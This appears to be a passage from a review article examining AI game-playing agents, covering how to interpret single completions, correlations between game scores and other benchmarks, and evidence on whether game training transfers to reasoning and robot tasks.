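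Completion time is useful for comparing agents that start from the same save, on the same difficulty and with the same goal. Even then, testers should report the success rate with it. An agent that finishes one run in ten, in 20 hours, and gets permanently stuck in the others is worse for most purposes than one that always finishes in 30 hours.

### One success in how many attempts?

An agent that finishes a game only 5% of the time will sometimes finish on its first attempt, so a single completion doesn't show that its success rate is high. A completion shows even less about reliability if a team can keep trying and publish the run that worked.

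Faldor and colleagues address part of this problem by stating that they describe the first launch they tried. They also say that one run can't show how reliably the method works. Lumine 2's reported completions in several games make it less likely that the Cyberpunk 2077 result was a fluke, but calculating a success rate would require the number of attempts at each game.

Repeating the Minecraft run would not be especially expensive. Ten runs at the same price would cost about $5,200, and on separate servers they could finish in little more than a day. If all ten succeeded, the true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, since an agent at that level would win ten out of ten about 5% of the time. That would still be much stronger evidence than one success in one run. Researchers could also report how many of the thirteen steps each run reached, to distinguish a team that died beside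 the dragon from one that never found iron.

The researchers would have to set a time or cost limit before measuring a success rate. A team that always comes back to life can keep trying for weeks, so without a limit, its success rate may depend more on how long the researchers are willing to wait than on how capable the agents are. The winning run would have failed under a 24-hour limit, because some of the dragon's healing crystals were still standing at that point.

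### Finding out why it worked

One completion proves that the agent can finish the game under the conditions of that run. For Minecraft, this was a real advance. In 2022, MineDojo called killing the dragon from a bare-handed start a "moonshot" goal. According to Scientific American, an earlier agent, Dreamer, needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, which takes an expert 20 to 30 minutes. The contrast shows how much further an agent can now get, but it doesn't measure progress in learning, because Dreamer had to learn the game by playing it, while Gemini 4 started with a great deal of knowledge.

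Finishing a game doesn't show which parts of the system made it possible. The Gemini agents had four players, shared notes, a pathfinding plugin and exact data about the world. Claude Opus 5's success suggests that a team isn't necessary, at least for an agent with good ready-made tools. To find out how much the team contributed in the Gemini run, researchers would have to run a single Gemini agent several times with everything else unchanged. They could test the shared notes or the ability to see through solid rock the same way, by removing one at a time. The runs are long, but they would show how much each part contributed, which another completion would not.

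Lumine 2 is easier for outsiders to study because anyone with the game and a suitable computer can run it and change the conditions. Hiding the map marker would be a good first experiment. Suppose the agent finished a three-hour part of the story in eight of ten runs with the marker but only one of ten without it. Its driving and fighting would be as good as before, but most of its apparent ability to find its way through the story would have come from the game's marker.

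## Does skill in games carry over to anything else?

People care how well an agent can hunt deer in Valheim mainly because they hope that an agent that plays well can also do something useful, such as operating a computer or guiding a robot. That hope can rest on the claim that game scores predict performance elsewhere, or on the claim that training in games improves it.

The claim that game scores predict performance on other tasks needs different evidence from the claim that training on games improves it. To test prediction, researchers have to give the same set of models both a game and another task, then check whether the scores agree. To test whether training helps, they have to take two copies of one model, train only one on games, and compare the copies on something other than games. The first claim can be true when the second is false, just as students who do well in Latin often do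 well in physics even if Latin lessons don't improve anyone's physics.

### Do game scores predict other scores?

Hu and colleagues compared how models ranked on the games in lmgame-Bench with how they ranked on 20 other benchmarks. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests rank the models in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes onto targets, correlated strongly with maths and coding tests. Ace Attorney correlated with a language test, and Tetris and 2048 with pattern-recognition tests.

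These pairings are plausible, but the evidence for them is weak. The correlations cover only eight of the benchmark's 13 models and five of its six games, leaving out Super Mario Bros because its scores varied too much between runs. With eight models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.96. Among 100 pairs of game and benchmark, about five would look significant by chance.

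The main difficulty is that some models are better than others at nearly everything, and a bigger sample wouldn't remove it. A company that trains a larger model on better data usually gets higher scores in maths, coding and games alike. *PACE* (2026) uses this overlap to predict scores on expensive agent tests from tests that involve no interaction and cost less to run. Even scores on *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of research into the inner workings of neural networks, have a rank correlation of 0.8 with a general index of model intelligence. That figure comes from only four models, and two random rankings of four models would agree at least that well one time in six.

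Researchers can check whether a game adds anything to what a general index already shows. Let x be the game score, y the score on a robot task and g the general index. The partial correlation between x and y, with g held fixed, is

(r_xy − r_xg r_yg) / √((1 − r_xg²)(1 − r_yg²)).

Suppose scores on the game and the robot task correlate at 0.81, and each correlates at 0.9 with the general index. The numerator is then 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0, so someone who already knew the index would learn nothing more about the robot task from the game score.

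*Game2Real-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest correlation of this kind, 0.935. It compares 25 models' scores on 1,000 questions about pictures of toy games with their scores on 400 questions about real photographs and videos that called for similar reasoning. But the models never played the games, and they ranged from ones with 2 billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nine of the 25 were versions of Qwen, so they were not 25 independent cases.

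As with GameHorizon-Bench, such a wide range of models makes a high correlation easy to get. Suppose two tests each measure general quality plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the models' quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the correlation is 20² / (20² + 5²), or 0.94. If that standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.5.

The toy games are a poor guide for choosing between models of similar quality, which is the choice people usually face. With the four skill categories weighted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 71.6% on the game questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 56.7%. On the real-world questions, Gemini was slightly ahead, with 61.3% to 59.5%.

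But general quality doesn't explain everything. *AgentVQA* (2026) is a set of questions about pictures from tasks that agents carry out. Its rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.67 with three general tests, but its spatial planning questions correlated at 0.895 with a physical track of an interactive benchmark, across 12 models. A test that closely resembles the job seems to predict performance better than a general one. How well a game predicts other results can vary just as much. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* (2025), the correlations between one dialogue game and various cognitive tests run from −0.04 to 0.98.

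### Robots and office work

Robot tasks show how much a test can miss when it involves no action. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, tested ten models on questions about space, on planning tasks such as household procedures, and on manipulating objects with a robot's arm and gripper. Four of them had almost the same score on the spatial questions:

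| Model | Spatial questions | Planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Qwen-Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |

Astra and Qwen-Max had about the same spatial scores, yet Astra completed more than twice as many planning tasks and more than four times as many manipulation tasks. These results didn't come from games, but they are another reason to distrust benchmarks that ask a model questions about games instead of having it play them.

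The evidence on computer use is only indirect. According to *cua-speedrun* (2026), developers of several models report above-human scores on OSWorld-Verified, a test of tasks on an ordinary desktop computer. In GameWorld, Ouyang and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model specialised for operating computers, completed 16.5% of the game tasks. That model is older than those with the record desktop scores, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap between desktop and game performance. Studies that test the same models on games and on office tasks lasting days are hard to find, so the idea that a model that plays games well will also be a good office assistant rests mostly on analogy.

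### Does playing games improve reasoning?

Hu and colleagues also tested the second claim. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, either on small Sokoban puzzles or on a simplified Tetris, and then gave it other tasks:

| Test | Before training | After Sokoban | After Tetris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks, 2-D version | 9.0 | 29.5 | 15.2 |
| Stacking blocks, text version | 64.7 | 64.1 | 66.2 |
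| Shopping on a simulated website | 7.0 | 19.1 | 13.4 |
| School maths problems | 89.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| Writing database queries | 25.0 | 17.5 | 19.8 |

Sokoban training improved planning on a grid and shopping, which also takes several steps. It didn't improve maths, and the score for database queries fell by 7.5 points. Yet across models, Sokoban scores had correlated strongly with maths and coding scores. This is what we would expect if the correlation came mainly from general quality: strong models are good at both Sokoban and maths, but practising Sokoban doesn't teach maths. The model already scored almost 90% on school maths, which left little room for improvement, but that can't explain the fall in the database score.

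*SIMA 2* reports losses as well. After its Gemini model learned to imitate people's play, its scores fell by 25.5% on a maths test, 16.3% on a science test and 4.0% on a coding test. Reinforcement learning then reduced the loss in maths to 15.4%, but increased the losses in science and coding to 19.5% and 8.4%. These are relative changes, so a model that had scored 60% in maths would have dropped to 44.7% and then risen to 50.8%.

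The team calls this a minor regression, but the science score fell by almost a fifth, which seems more than minor. The scores fell even though SIMA 2's training included non-game data. The losses show that an agent can get much better at 3-D games without getting better at maths, science or coding. They don't show that games in particular are bad for reasoning, because a model can forget old skills when it trains on almost any narrow new task.

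Whether skill in a game carries over may depend on how the model learned it. *Play to Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on simple arcade games improved a model's answers to visual maths questions. When the researchers instead trained the model to copy example answers from the game Snake, its maths score fell by 9.7% and its geometry score by 12.7%. A model that copies moves can learn just which key goes with which picture, which is unlikely to help with geometry. Training with rewards may lead it to develop a way of working out the next move, which is more likely to be useful there.

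The fairest comparison between games and other kinds of training comes from *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026). They used the same recipe to train copies of a small Qwen model on 100 maths problems, 100 coding problems or 100 game tasks displayed as grids of text symbols. They then tested each copy on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of reasoning puzzles. The model got 56.04% right before this training, 58.98% after training on code, 62.29% after maths and 63.48% after games.

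Most of the gain was not specific to games, since training on maths produced a gain of 6.25 points, compared with 7.44 for games. The 1.19-point difference has a 95% interval of 0.38 to 2.02, but this accounts only for the choice of problems. Variation between training runs could reverse a difference this small. Reasoning Gym also includes games and graph puzzles, which are similar to what the model had practised. On harder tests of competition maths and software engineering, the changes were inconclusive.

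Some experiments with puzzles have found larger effects. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes a training stage that gave a 7-billion-parameter model only logic puzzles with constraints, and no maths. The share of very hard maths problems that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts then rose from 16% to 36%. Leaving out maths mattered because an earlier project, Enigmata, had mixed maths problems into its puzzle training, and nobody could tell which had helped. But one success in 32 attempts is an easy standard to meet. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have risen from about 0.5% to 1.4%.

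*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training on moves that a search program had ranked from best to worst. One small model's average on six maths benchmarks rose from 24.1 to 36.6, but the benefit depended on the model. This one was a "base" model, which has had little or no training in answering questions. Some of its gain may have come from learning to work through a problem in steps, which many other kinds of material could also have taught it.

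Researchers can also put a solved game in a model's prompt as an example, without training the model. Liu and colleagues tried this with four models before asking them real-world questions. The example helped several models with problems about constraints, but all four got worse at noticing fine visual detail, and the average score fell slightly.

### From the screen to a robot

*SIMA 2* offers the best-known hint that skill in games could carry over to realistic surroundings. Before the agent practised in worlds generated by Genie 3, the team tested it in photorealistic forests and city streets generated by the same model. It managed to walk to particular places and objects in a wide range of these scenes. The team assessed the runs only qualitatively, with no success rate, so the results show that the agent doesn't depend on game-like graphics, but not how often it got lost. The scenes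 also resembled the real world only in appearance, since the agent still moved by pressing keys and had no physical body to keep upright.

Other researchers have tested game training on robots. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, recorded people playing games, including each key press and mouse movement. They also used gameplay videos from YouTube, but these don't show what the player pressed, so they trained a model to work out each action from the frames just before and after it. They used this model to label about 1,000 hours of video. They then trained a small vision-language model on this material before training it on robot data.

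| Game data | Simulated manipulation | Simulated navigation | Real robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 75.3% | 70% |
| 259 hours of recorded play | 96.6% | 75.3% | 80% |
| The same, plus the labelled videos | 92.2% | 83.3% | 80% |

The table shows that the recorded play didn't improve navigation. Adding the videos didn't improve manipulation any further, and may have undone some of the gain from the recorded play. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation needs precise examples, while navigation depends more on high-level planning. The result for the real arm is weak evidence because each version had only 30 attempts at putting a blue cube in a box. The improvement from 70% to 80% is only three more successes, which could easily be luck.

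*Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining* (Zhou, Shan and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same recordings with a stronger model that could already control robots. On the same set of simulated tasks, its success rate rose from 85.90% to 90.55%, or 93 more successes in 2,000 attempts. Success rates rose on 24 of the 40 tasks and fell on ten. The robot put two mugs on their plates in 30 of 50 attempts, up from 14, but put soup and tomato sauce in a basket in only 24, down from 42.

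The games may not have caused the overall gain. The game-trained version had 12,400 more training updates than the other, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the games from that of the extra training. A third version with the same number of extra updates on other videos would have helped settle the question.

*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) reports an experiment with a better control and a real robot. People played purpose-made games with their bare hands, and a model learned from the recordings where a hand should touch an object and what should happen next. A Unitree G1 humanoid robot then used the model's predictions along with a few demonstrations of each task. It succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 30 without the predictions. When the researchers kept the extra model but skipped its game training, the robot succeeded in only 28, so the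 gain came from the game training rather than the larger system.

This is the most convincing of the robot results, but researchers designed the games to resemble the robot's work. Reaching for an object with a bare hand involves much of what the robot has to do, unlike pressing a key to pick up a log in Valheim.

### What games leave out

The log shows the biggest gap, which is touch. In most games, an object within reach goes into the player's bag at the press of a key. A robot has to hold it. If two fingers squeeze a glass of mass m from opposite sides, each with force N, friction supports the glass only if

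2μN ≥ mg,

where μ measures how much the surfaces grip and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A 300-gram glass needs about 2.9 newtons from each finger when it is dry and μ is 0.5. If it is wet and μ drops to 0.2, it needs about 7.4 newtons. The two glasses may look the same to a camera, and an agent that has learned only from pictures and key presses has never had to feel one slip. Huang and colleagues saw related failures in their robot tests, where an agent could move the gripper precisely and still not have hold of the object.

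Games also make most mistakes reversible, which can teach an agent bad habits. The Gemini agents' deliberate jumps into Minecraft's void were sensible play because players respawn after dying, but almost no other setting has such a rule. An office agent can't recover a confidential email after sending it to the wrong customer, and a high game score doesn't show that the agent would check the address first.

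Goals are also clearer in games than in everyday tasks. Cyberpunk 2077 displays the next objective, and a benchmark needs instructions whose completion somebody can check. A person who asks a robot to tidy the kitchen has probably not decided whether the half-finished jigsaw on the table counts as mess. The robot has to guess, ask or leave it alone, and the best choice depends on whose jigsaw it is.

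Most characters in games follow scripts, which an agent can learn. A scripted driver may flee along a fixed route or brake when a car comes close. Real people are harder to predict. A pedestrian may step off the kerb, see a friend and turn back. Online games have human players, but they have all agreed to the same rules and usually want to win. A colleague may change the task halfway through, contradict yesterday's instructions or be in a bad mood.

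### How much should carry over?

The best argument for transfer is that many tasks in games require the same skills as tasks elsewhere. An agent looking for the way out of a cave has to remember where it has already been, and so does a robot looking for a storeroom in an unfamiliar hospital. Both have to choose a route, notice when it is blocked and find another. Games let agents practice these skills in a wide variety of conditions. In Space Engineers, for example, gravity differs from place to place, so an agent can't rely on a single rule for how things fall.

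Game data also links what an agent sees to what it does, unlike ordinary text and photographs. Games are especially close to computer use. *Game-TARS* learned from games, websites and desktop programs using the same mouse movements and key presses for all of them. Recording games takes less labor than recording robots. Choi and colleagues recorded 335 hours of play with 14 people in one month, while a robot dataset of similar size took a year and 50 people at 13 institutions.

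The best argument against transfer is that two tasks can require different skills that go by the same name. "Planning" in Sokoban means not pushing a box into a corner, and the model trained on it got worse at writing database queries, which also takes planning. A model can also win by learning rules that don't generalize. *Stratagem* (2026) gives the example of "King beats Queen", a rule that is useful only in one card game. Skills often fail to carry over even between games, and an agent trained to shoot in one may be unable to jump in another. Moving from a game to a kitchen is a much larger change, since the agent must also deal with touch, lasting damage and unpredictable people, which its training in the game didn't cover.

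The experiments fit a modest version of the first argument. Game training has helped most when the new task closely resembled the game, as with the bare-handed games and the humanoid robot. When the resemblance was loose, it has helped little or done some harm. In all three robot studies, games gave the model a better start, but it also learned from demonstrations of the robot tasks. None of the studies tested an agent on a robot after training it only on games.
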